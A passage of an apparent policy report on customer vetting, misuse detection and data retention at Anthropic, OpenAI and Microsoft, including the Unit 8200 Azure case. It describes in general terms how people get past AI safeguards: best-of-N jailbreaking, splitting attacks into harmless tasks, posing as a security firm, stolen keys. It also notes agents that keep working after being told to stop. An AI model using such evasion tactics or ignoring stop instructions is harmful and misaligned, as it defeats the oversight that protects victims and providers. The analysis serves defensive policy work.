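The DeepSeek traffic included requests for Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, which could have been for either training or evaluation. Anthropic inferred training from the volume, the repetition and the narrow focus on valuable abilities. But because it doesn't sell to Chinese companies, it only needed to show who was behind the accounts, not what the laboratories did with the answers. A rule about who may buy can therefore help enforce a rule about what the model may be used for, but it also excludes buyers who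 would have used the model properly.

According to Anthropic, the laboratories bought access from commercial resellers, which spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Some of these customers may not have known they shared a service with a laboratory, and a ban would have cut them off too. OpenAI's approval rule for resellers might help, because a legitimate reseller knows its own customers, but it doesn't stop resellers that never apply.

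Anthropic responded by sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which it called the routes fraudsters exploited most often. Special access for security researchers can therefore attract the people it is supposed to keep out, which may partly explain why Anthropic now wants credentials it can look up.

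### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic cut off every customer from both models in response to a US government order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the order as covering all locations outside the United States and foreign persons inside it.

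A weakness in Fable's safeguards triggered the export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic thought the response excessive. In its tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the concerns. Neither explanation involves a customer lying about its identity.

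The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied inside the United States too, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended everyone, including Americans it could have kept serving.

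None of the usual business checks would have solved this. A company register can show that a bank is American, but not that the analyst typing the prompt is Canadian. Even a photo ID may not show the user's nationality, since Anthropic accepts driving licences, which usually don't state it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises customers as well as developers to consider whether they need internal controls to evaluate users' nationality.

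The government's first relaxation avoided the problem. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees without a licence, after officials had weighed the risk that it would be diverted to others. Anthropic then only had to check whether a customer was on the list, and could rely on the customer to know who worked there. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

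Anthropic says it has hundreds of millions of users, so collecting passports from all of them in case of another such order would not be worth the burden. Enterprise customers could instead keep records of their employees' nationality and agree to exclude particular groups when the law requires it. Anthropic would be relying on self-certification, but an employer usually knows its employees' nationality better than a model provider does.

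### What bank checks catch, cost and exclude

Banks have made know-your-customer checks for decades because the law requires them. A bank typically identifies the person opening the account, looks for anyone who owns 25 per cent or more of a company, screens the names against sanctions lists and asks what the account is for. Anthropic's threshold of more than 50 per cent would miss many owners that a bank would look for, though a minority owner is less likely to decide what the company does.

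These checks are fairly good at catching false names and people on a list, but less good at catching a front man with genuine papers. A bank also has to take the customer's word about the purpose until money starts to move. The bank can then see the sender, the recipient and the amount, and the transfer may itself be the crime. An AI provider sees a request for code but not any break-in that follows, because that happens on somebody else's computer.

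Much of the burden of vetting falls on honest customers, who have to find documents and wait for approval. Banks may also decide that some customers are too much trouble to investigate. Refugees without papers, charities that work in war zones and small money-transfer firms can all find it hard to open an account. Vetted access to AI could exclude people similarly. A skilled tester who founded a company six months ago can't use Anthropic's route for small firms, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access after finding a technical error in its verification process, and invited them to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back. Its support staff can't override a refusal or give details of the checks behind it.

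Banks limit the burden of customer checks by examining risky customers more closely, and an AI provider could do the same. Suppose it has 500,000 business accounts and asks all of them for a photo ID. If 2 per cent refuse or give up, it loses 10,000 customers. If it asks only the 5,000 accounts that share payment details or send coordinated traffic, it loses 100 at the same rate. But the provider can spot these accounts only once they are in use, so a laboratory collecting answers to copy the model would already have some of them.

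## An investigation without reading customer data: Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry

Microsoft rents storage, computing power and AI services to Israel's defence ministry through Azure, its cloud platform. It knew who its customer was, and a defence ministry would pass almost any identity check. In 2025 Microsoft had to find out whether a military intelligence unit was using Azure for mass surveillance of Palestinians, which Microsoft's terms prohibit. It investigated without opening any of the ministry's files.

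### From "no evidence" to a cut-off

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen sharply after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, a later AP article published by SecurityWeek, says internal Microsoft data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, and showed heavy use of AI translation. According to AP, the military used Azure to compile intercepted calls and messages, which it then checked against its own targeting systems.

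Microsoft responded nearly three months later with an unsigned blog post, which according to Fortune was apparently its first public acknowledgement of how deeply it was involved in the war. Microsoft (2025) had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm, which it did not name. It found "no evidence" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. But it acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in clouds run by other companies. The next allegation, however, concerned data on Microsoft's own servers.

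On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published a joint investigation that drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of phone calls to a separate area of Azure, which Microsoft engineers had helped design. Sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour". Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft replied that it had not known of any such surveillance and that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity.

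Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultant. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain subscriptions belonging to the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. He said the review had found evidence that supported "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

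Some press reports went further than he did. The AP reported that the review had found Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* relayed a Guardian report that Microsoft had told Israeli officials the unit had violated its terms. Microsoft may well have been blunter in private, but it has not said publicly that the recordings existed or that the ministry broke the contract.

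### What the business records could support

Smith wrote that Microsoft does not open customers' content "in this type of investigation". He gave the company's promise of privacy as the reason and did not mention a technical obstacle. He also said the promise had business value. A hospital or another government that rents storage from Microsoft would want to know that a newspaper article isn't enough to make the company read its files.

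The investigators therefore used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Records like these can support some parts of the allegation much better than others:

| Part of the allegation | Relevant business records | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The military stored vast amounts of data in the Netherlands | Storage use and bills | Close to conclusive |
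| Much of the data belonged to Unit 8200 | Subscription details, emails with the unit | Good, if the subscriptions are labelled correctly |
| The files were recorded phone calls | Use of transcription and translation, engineers' messages | Indirect |
| The unit recorded the population at large | Hours of audio transcribed | Suggestive, if the total is too large for a list of suspects |
| Officers used the recordings to plan air strikes | Perhaps a remark in an email | Very weak |

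Investigators can learn little about the content of data from its volume alone. According to the leaked documents, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were stored in the Netherlands in July 2025, which +972 Magazine equated to about 200 million hours of audio. The magazine added that it was impossible to tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, since dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft. The same space would hold nearly six million hours of video at two gigabytes an hour, and Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) notes that the army also processes footage from drones and surveillance cameras.

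Records of AI use can narrow this down, because cloud companies usually charge for transcription by the length of the audio. If an agency monitored 30,000 suspects who each spent an hour a day on the phone, it would collect about 11 million hours of calls a year. A bill for 100 million hours would be hard to explain unless the agency was collecting calls much more widely, and the provider could see this without listening to any of them. Microsoft has not published any such figure or said which AI services its evidence concerned.

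Microsoft already had billing records in May, when it found nothing wrong, and AP's reporters had obtained some of its internal usage data by February. The two reviews reached different results partly because the May review focused on whether the technology had harmed people in Gaza, which invoices could hardly show. The August report also named a unit, a country and a type of file, so the investigators knew which subscriptions to examine. Microsoft cited the "additional and precise allegations" when it opened the second review. Business records seem good for testing a specific accusation but poor for discovering one. Microsoft's finding of "no evidence" in May meant little, because much of the evidence would have been in files it had decided not to open.

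An AI provider whose customer has zero data retention (ZDR) would be in a similar position. It would still have invoices, telemetry, sales emails and support requests, and the emails and support requests may be the most useful. If a police force asks the support desk how to match faces from 3,000 street cameras, the provider learns a good deal about the force's purpose without reading its prompts.

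Microsoft also gave the ministry's representatives a chance to show that their use of the disabled services was consistent with its terms, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026. The summary does not give their answer. This put the burden of proof on the ministry, which probably could not have met it without revealing intelligence files. That is harsh but defensible for a decision to stop supplying a service. It would be much harder to defend if Microsoft had also been claiming damages.

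### What Covington could add

Covington examined Microsoft's records, whereas an accounting firm in a licence audit examines the customer's machines. Neither Covington nor the consultant opened any of the ministry's content. Covington could therefore check whether Microsoft had overlooked or misread its own evidence, but it could see no more of what the ministry had stored than Microsoft could.

This was still worth doing, because Microsoft's headquarters may not have known everything its local staff knew. According to +972 Magazine, the engineers who worked with Unit 8200 included former members of the unit. One intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary weren't supposed to be told exactly what the data was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The May review relied partly on interviews, which are a weak method if the people who know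 the most can't talk freely. An outside lawyer who reads their emails is more likely to find out what they knew, and has less reason than a colleague to be lenient.

The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), citing the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reported that Microsoft had examined whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026, and several managers from its governance division reportedly left too. Microsoft's final summary doesn't mention the departures or whether the subsidiary was open enough.

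Covington's independence also had limits. Microsoft chose the firm, defined its task and then asked it for advice on improving the company's processes. The unnamed firm in the first review was also an outsider, and it didn't find the problem. Future customers and campaigners can judge such an investigation only by what the company publishes, and Microsoft published very little. In August 2025 it promised to publish the review's factual findings, but the summary covers them in a few sentences and repeats the two examples from September, without volumes, dates or the name of the unit.

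Shortly before the summary appeared, the digital rights group EFF had joined Amnesty International, Access Now and others in asking Microsoft to release the findings. Microsoft has some reason to refuse, since customers expect it to keep their account details confidential. But it could have removed the sensitive details and published the investigators' method, such as which subscriptions they checked and how they linked them to the unit. Without that, outsiders have to trust Microsoft's account of an investigation into its own customer.

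### Fifty days to move the data

Microsoft cut off access fifty days after the August article. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites the Guardian as reporting that the Dutch data centre had held up to 8,000 terabytes of data, which the unit hastily moved after the article was published. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment.

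Moving 8,000 terabytes over the 50 days would mean transferring 160 terabytes a day. A cloud company should be able to see a transfer of that size in its network records without opening any files. Yet Microsoft cites only "public reporting" for its statement that the ministry apparently planned to move the data. It has not disclosed any evidence of its own of a transfer.

Microsoft could have frozen the subscriptions in August, but it would have been acting on a newspaper report against a customer it had cleared three months earlier. It might instead have kept a locked copy of the data that nobody could read until the dispute was over. That would have preserved the evidence, but Microsoft would have been holding a customer's secrets, and possibly millions of private conversations, against the customer's wishes. A provider that wants this option should write it into the contract beforehand.

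AP asked Microsoft how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to any of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, but Microsoft would not answer. Microsoft could watch for sudden growth in storage and transcription elsewhere, but if the unit divided 8,000 terabytes among 200 subscriptions, each would receive only 40 terabytes, which might look like an ordinary backup. Laboratories copying Anthropic's models used the same tactic when they spread their requests over thousands of accounts.

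An Israeli security official told AP that the cut-off would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* said the cut-off was liable to harm national security, because monitoring calls helps the army detect planned attacks. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that other officials said the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data.

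A court case in the United States has since cast doubt on whether those backups were complete. The Yeshiva World's *Microsoft Cloud Restrictions Complicate U.S. Case Against October 7 Suspect* reported in October 2026 on filings in the prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the October 7 attacks. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had given the FBI six recordings of calls on his phone lines. A Shin Bet representative said Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. The defendant asked the court to stop the authentication of the recordings, and the report mentioned no ruling.

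If the report is accurate, this is better public evidence that Azure held recorded calls than anything Microsoft has released. It is also hard to reconcile with the military's statement to +972 Magazine that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. But recordings of one suspect are not evidence of mass surveillance, because an agency might collect them under a much narrower programme. The case also shows that when a provider cuts off storage, other people may lose data they need for legitimate reasons. An AI provider that blocks an account can usually avoid this by letting the customer export its records, though this would also let a guilty customer keep them.

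Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft employee who organised protests against its work with Israel, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but objected that it affected only a few services for one unit. In a letter published in *Israel/Palestine* (2025), Human Rights Watch and other groups urged Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the authorities in Ireland, where Microsoft has its European headquarters. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* describes the council's allegation that the company facilitated war crimes and obscured evidence of illegal processing. A regulator could use legal powers to demand evidence that Microsoft chose not to examine, if the evidence still exists.

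The decision may also have lost Microsoft a good deal of business. In 2023 it had expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to the leaked documents. Globes reported, according to The Decoder, that the ministry wants a smaller contract when it renews at the end of 2026, and that military IT units have moved much of their work to Amazon and Google. Berger warns that security agencies may avoid private suppliers altogether if such cut-offs become common, but he thinks technology companies can be an important check on surveillance because courts and internal watchdogs often defer to the security services. Microsoft can decide what it is willing to supply, but because it can see only its customer's bills, it is badly placed to judge whether a secret programme is lawful.

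### Insiders as a source of detection

Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Leaked Microsoft documents showed the Guardian where the data was and how much there was, and Israeli intelligence officers explained what it was for. Microsoft's records later matched the reported storage, but this was not fully independent confirmation because the report had used Microsoft documents. Microsoft could do little to check the officers' accounts, which were independent of those documents.

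Tips from insiders can supply the evidence of purpose that metadata lacks, but a provider can't count on receiving them. This customer was at the centre of a war, Microsoft's employees were protesting, and three newsrooms worked on the story. A little-known contractor that tracks migrants for a local government would be less likely to attract that attention, so the absence of a tip is poor evidence that a customer is complying. Tips can also come late. The unit had reportedly been storing calls on Azure since 2022, about three years before Microsoft acted.

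In June 2026 Microsoft announced changes that might bring it such information sooner. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported that the company would strengthen its reviews of national security work before signing contracts. Microsoft also plans to review its policies periodically, give employees more guidance, and re-examine what should trigger additional checks on a customer. A planned jump in storage would be an obvious trigger. Internal documents from 2023 noted that Unit 8200's leaders hoped to increase their data on Microsoft's servers tenfold, which should have prompted someone to ask what they intended to store.

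Microsoft is also reviewing how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries. This could matter more than the other changes, because an engineer with a clearance may learn what a customer is doing and be legally forbidden to tell headquarters. Microsoft could at least require a second cleared employee, from outside the sales team, to review such projects.

Employees can now report concerns, anonymously if they wish, through a channel called Trusted Technology Review. Some may hesitate because AP counted more than a dozen employees fired or arrested after protests over Gaza, though filing a report is different from protesting in an executive's office. The channel is for Microsoft's own staff, so an Israeli officer who objected to how his unit used the recordings would probably still have to go to a journalist.

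## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and the objections to it

Microsoft kept its promise not to open the Israeli ministry's files, and its first review found nothing. Anthropic took the opposite approach in June 2026, requiring organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) to give it up wherever they used its strongest models and to allow their prompts and responses to be kept for 30 days.

### What changed on 9 June

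The rule took effect on the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two models share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for computer security and biology, and is generally available. Only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* applied the rule "on every platform where these models are offered", and to any later model of similar ability that the company designated. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company added the 5.1 versions on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November.

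Consumers noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR), directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that the rule overrode the agreements these customers had negotiated, with no way to opt out. That was true for anyone who wanted Fable, but customers could keep ZDR by staying with older models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

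A customer could also split its work between workspaces, which are separate areas of its account. The insurer from the earlier examples could switch on retention in one workspace, use Fable there to update old software, and keep ZDR for its claims tool in another. The two workspaces would need to be separate because Anthropic does not offer ZDR in any workspace that can access a covered model.

The change was bigger for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, which resells models through a service called Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explains that the makers of earlier models never saw what Bedrock customers typed. Anthropic's help page said the retained data would stay in the customer's AWS environment, but AWS told customers that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary", as The Information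 reported.

### Who could read the logs

Under the first version of the rule, Anthropic's employees could see a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations, using software that blocked copying, exporting and downloading. Each time a reviewer opened a conversation, the system recorded it in a tamper-proof log. Anthropic also promised not to train models on the data.

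Anthropic later published a revised page, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, with looser wording.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read a conversation | It is flagged for "potential serious harm", or the customer asks in writing | Through a "controlled access path", for example after a flag for potential harm |
| Reviewers' software | Blocks export, copying and downloading | Not mentioned |
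| When data is kept beyond 30 days | It is part of a safety investigation, or the law requires it | Automated systems have flagged it, or the law requires it |

The change in the last row could affect many more conversations. A person has to decide to open an investigation, but a classifier can raise a flag automatically, and most flags for rare misuse are false. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) says that Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years. Anthropic could therefore store many of a large customer's innocent sessions long after the 30 days. Its practice may not have changed as much as its wording, since its list of covered models still refers to a safety investigation.

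The tamper-proof log should deter idle curiosity, but it can't show whether a reviewer had a good reason to look. Anthropic offers "eligible" organisations audit logs of access to their data. Other customers have to trust Anthropic to check its own staff.

### Comparing requests over time

Anthropic argues that software can recognise some misuse only by comparing many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. If each variation independently had a 1 per cent chance, 300 of them would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. However, a provider could notice this attack within the hour by counting each account's blocked requests, without storing a month of text.

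Attacks split into harmless-looking requests are harder to catch. Fortune (2025) describes an espionage campaign in which the attackers told Claude they were a security firm and gave it small tasks that each seemed harmless. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers send a certain kind of request three times as often as honest customers do. One such request raises the odds to only 3 in 100,000. Twelve of them, if they were independent evidence, would multiply the original odds by 3¹², or about 531,000, and the chance that the account was an attacker's would be 84 per cent. In practice the requests may not be independent evidence, because a real security firm might send the same twelve.

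If the provider deleted the text and kept only a running score for each account, it couldn't recalculate old scores when it learned something new. If investigators discover in the third week that a campaign used a particular server, they can search stored prompts from the first week for its address, which they couldn't do with a score. The investigation can last longer than 30 days, because Anthropic can keep material that belongs to it, but the first suspicion has to come within 30 days, before Anthropic deletes the text.

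OpenAI accepts much of this argument. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, on a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. But OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic over whether the provider's staff needed access to the text.

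None of this explains why Anthropic had to include customers with ZDR. A criminal who opens an account under a false name is unlikely to have ZDR, because customers have to arrange it, so Anthropic could already store his requests. The rule mainly added the traffic of known organisations, such as banks, to what Anthropic stores. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the reason that some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. Without the rule, Anthropic would not store the requests of a thief who used the key of a bank with ZDR.

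### The September threat report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Chinese-speaking operators probably based in Changsha targeted about 50 organisations, including several government agencies. Two were undergraduates. The group took student records from an education technology company, got into a retailer's production systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Its AI agents also searched security products for unknown flaws, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

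Anthropic doesn't say what first alerted it to this group, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a classifier, a pattern across accounts or a tip. Its investigators found evidence that no single request would have contained, such as parallel projects that shared tools and thousands of calls to software for taking programs apart. They probably needed records of many sessions to see it.

However, the group's agents saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions, and used them to resume work in later sessions. A classifier that read one resumed session might therefore have seen much of the campaign. When agents reload their history this way, providers may need stored logs less than Anthropic's argument implies, at least if the attacker is this careless.

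For some other operations, Anthropic does describe how it found them:

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | What stored requests could add |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic | A tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group | Confirmation of the tip |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Existing investigations in the region; near-identical articles that appeared within three minutes | Proof that the agency used Claude to write them |
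| Chinese laboratories copying Claude | Metadata, irregular activity and purpose-built classifiers | Which abilities they tried to copy |

In the first two cases, much of the evidence came from outside the prompts. Stored text was probably more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. This resembles Microsoft's experience with its billing records, except that stored prompts can reveal much more about a customer's purpose.

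Two further cases involved stolen keys. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking political parties, media and think tanks with stolen keys, and mixed the requests with those of the keys' owners. A 30-day log would have held all the requests from the three-week campaign if Anthropic had become suspicious within about nine days of its end. To have all the requests from the month-long campaign, Anthropic would have needed to act almost as soon as the attacks stopped.

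But the stolen keys had worked for weeks by then, so whatever Anthropic was storing hadn't exposed the thieves quickly. Some break-ins took only two or three hours. Logs could help Anthropic trace and warn the victims of such an attack, but would rarely help it intervene in time.

The threat report is also a poor test of the rule. Apart from one case of copying, all the misuse ran on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover. Anthropic caught these operations under its existing arrangements, and it doesn't say whether any owner of a stolen key had ZDR. The cases support comparing requests, but they provide no evidence that storing ZDR customers' traffic caught anyone.

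The lack of Fable cases could mean that its safeguards work. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory, gave up trying to copy Fable's security skills and switched to Opus 4.6 and an American rival's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable had also been available for only about two of the nine months. But if Anthropic needs stored logs to catch espionage, it is odd that the rule excludes the models on which it found espionage. Anthropic would presumably answer that a stronger model can do more damage, which justifies a greater intrusion.

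### Customers that held back

Microsoft reacted within a day. On 10 June, Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) relayed a report that the company was restricting its employees' use of the model. The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported that employees could not select Fable in their internal version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but could still use other Claude models under zero data retention (ZDR). Microsoft still offered Fable to its customers, and its subsidiary GitHub (2026) told them that Fable, unlike the other Claude models in Copilot, required data retention.

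Microsoft's lawyers were still reviewing the rule when the US government's order took Fable off the market on 12 June. The 30-day rule still applied when Anthropic restored access on 1 July, as Lutkus (2026) warned regulated firms in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test for AI, also declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. A test loses much of its value if the company being tested has a copy, even if nobody there intends to look at it.

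On 14 September, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relayed a report that more companies were limiting which models their employees could use and for which tasks. The article traced the problem to Anthropic's June rule. But these companies feared that AI developers would train models on their intellectual property, although Anthropic had said it would not train on the retained data, and they also distrusted OpenAI. The limits at Nvidia and Palantir are therefore only partly evidence of opposition to the rule.

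The security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe endorsed the rule in Anthropic's original announcement, though Stripe later welcomed the chance to keep the logs itself.

The decision was harder for regulated firms. Willing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, hospitals and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy frameworks and the European Union's data protection law. This claim is too broad, because European law lets companies use a supplier to store personal data under a suitable contract, and Anthropic offered covered models in some configurations to customers bound by American health privacy rules.

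Anthropic reports more specific concerns from its customers. A firm that takes on a new company to hold its data may have to notify all its clients and update their contracts. Separate rules restrict who may see privileged legal papers, non-public information or drug-safety reports. For many firms, approving Fable was probably slow and expensive, and using it was probably illegal only for some of their work.

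Anthropic has published no figure for the sales it lost. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that many businesses declined Fable 5, but gives no number. Even an exact count of those businesses would overstate the damage, since a company that refused Fable could keep paying for Opus. In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would annoy customers used to zero data retention, and that the company might lose business if rivals didn't adopt a similar rule. On 19 August OpenAI promised business customers zero data retention on its most capable models, so those who disliked Anthropic's rule had an obvious alternative.

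Anthropic's response suggests that the retention rule was a substantial burden. Anthropic discussed a replacement for the rule with more than 100 companies, including a quarter of the 100 largest in the United States, and said it would not charge for the replacement.

### Storage, reading and custody

Customers who disliked the rule had different reasons, and a change that satisfied one might do nothing for another.

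Some objected to any stored copy, because a hacker could steal it or a court could demand it. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this didn't affect ZDR customers, because it had never stored their data. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) rightly separates where a mandatory copy is stored from whether it exists. A customer worried about court orders gains little if the copy moves to its own servers, because a court can order the customer to hand it over.

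Others might have accepted a stored copy if no outsider could read it. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes the concern that an investigation could expose flagged Microsoft data to a rival. Software that blocks copying doesn't stop a reviewer from remembering an unreleased product. But human review protects customers too, because a person can recognise a false alarm before Anthropic suspends the account. Many regulated customers agreed that someone should review the alerts, but wanted their own employees to do it.

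A third complaint was that the rule added Anthropic to the companies that held a customer's data. A bank that used Bedrock had already examined Amazon's security and explained the arrangement to its clients, and now it had to do the same for Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that AWS had turned from a neutral broker into a "passthrough".

AWS later addressed this complaint by telling customers that Fable 5.1 didn't require sharing data with Anthropic. AWS would keep prompts and responses within its own boundary for up to 30 days, and Amazon's staff would do any human review. AWS's *Data retention* now describes sharing with the model's maker as a "legacy" setting. Keeping the data within AWS didn't help customers who objected to storage or to strangers reading their prompts.

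| Arrangement | Stored copy | Who may read it | Held by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The June rule, for direct customers | Yes | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 through Bedrock | Yes | Amazon staff | No |
| Fable with ZDR | No, apart from the usual exceptions | Nobody, as a rule | No |

The arrangement with AWS may also have weakened the analysis that the rule was meant to allow. If Anthropic can't see the text from Bedrock, it can't easily compare that text with the requests it receives directly. An attacker with a stolen key for each route could split the work between them, and each company would see only part of it.

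### ZDR returns for some customers

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it announced that eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention (ZDR) until Anthropic was ready to let them keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. This exemption covers the Fable models but not Mythos. The 30-day rule remains the default, although some headlines in early September said Anthropic had dropped it.

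The exemption is also temporary, and customers may use it only for their own internal business applications, although Anthropic can agree to let certain products built on Claude pass it on to their own business customers. Anthropic or the cloud company contacts eligible customers, and others can ask to be considered. Anthropic may change or withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse. It later extended the offer to Fable 5.2.

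The usage policy and the real-time classifiers still apply to exempt customers, so Anthropic can block a dangerous request when it arrives, but it can't compare the text with what the same account sent the week before. Limiting the exemption to internal use excludes many products whose end users nobody has vetted. It doesn't protect against a thief using an employee's key, which was Anthropic's best reason for applying the retention rule to these customers. Anthropic apparently decided to accept this risk for a few months. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

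## Logs kept by the customer and searched by the provider

OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced systems that address the objections to Anthropic's 30-day rule. In each, the customer keeps the text, and the provider's software searches it for misuse that shows up only across many requests. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and began a public beta in late November.

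IBM also leaves its records with the customer, but its meter measures only processor capacity, while these newer systems scan the text. The two companies differ on who is told when the software finds a possible violation, which matters most when the customer itself is breaking the terms.

### A request under Private Safety Processing

Suppose a bank uses an OpenAI model with zero data retention (ZDR), and a thief steals one of the bank's API keys. When the thief sends requests, OpenAI's existing safety systems check each one in isolation. Under ordinary ZDR, OpenAI would keep none of the text, but with Private Safety Processing, the text stays in storage that the bank controls. The bank must configure this storage and meet other technical requirements, which OpenAI sets out in a separate guide.

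Automated systems then read the stored text together with related requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives examples of problems this could detect, including attacks spread over several requests and an AI agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

If the systems find a risk, the bank receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only a safety signal, a short alert with a category and a severity but none of the underlying text. It might learn that the bank's account had triggered a severe alert for a cyberattack, but not which computers the thief was attacking. OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff still can't open the text, with the usual exception for images that may show child sexual abuse.

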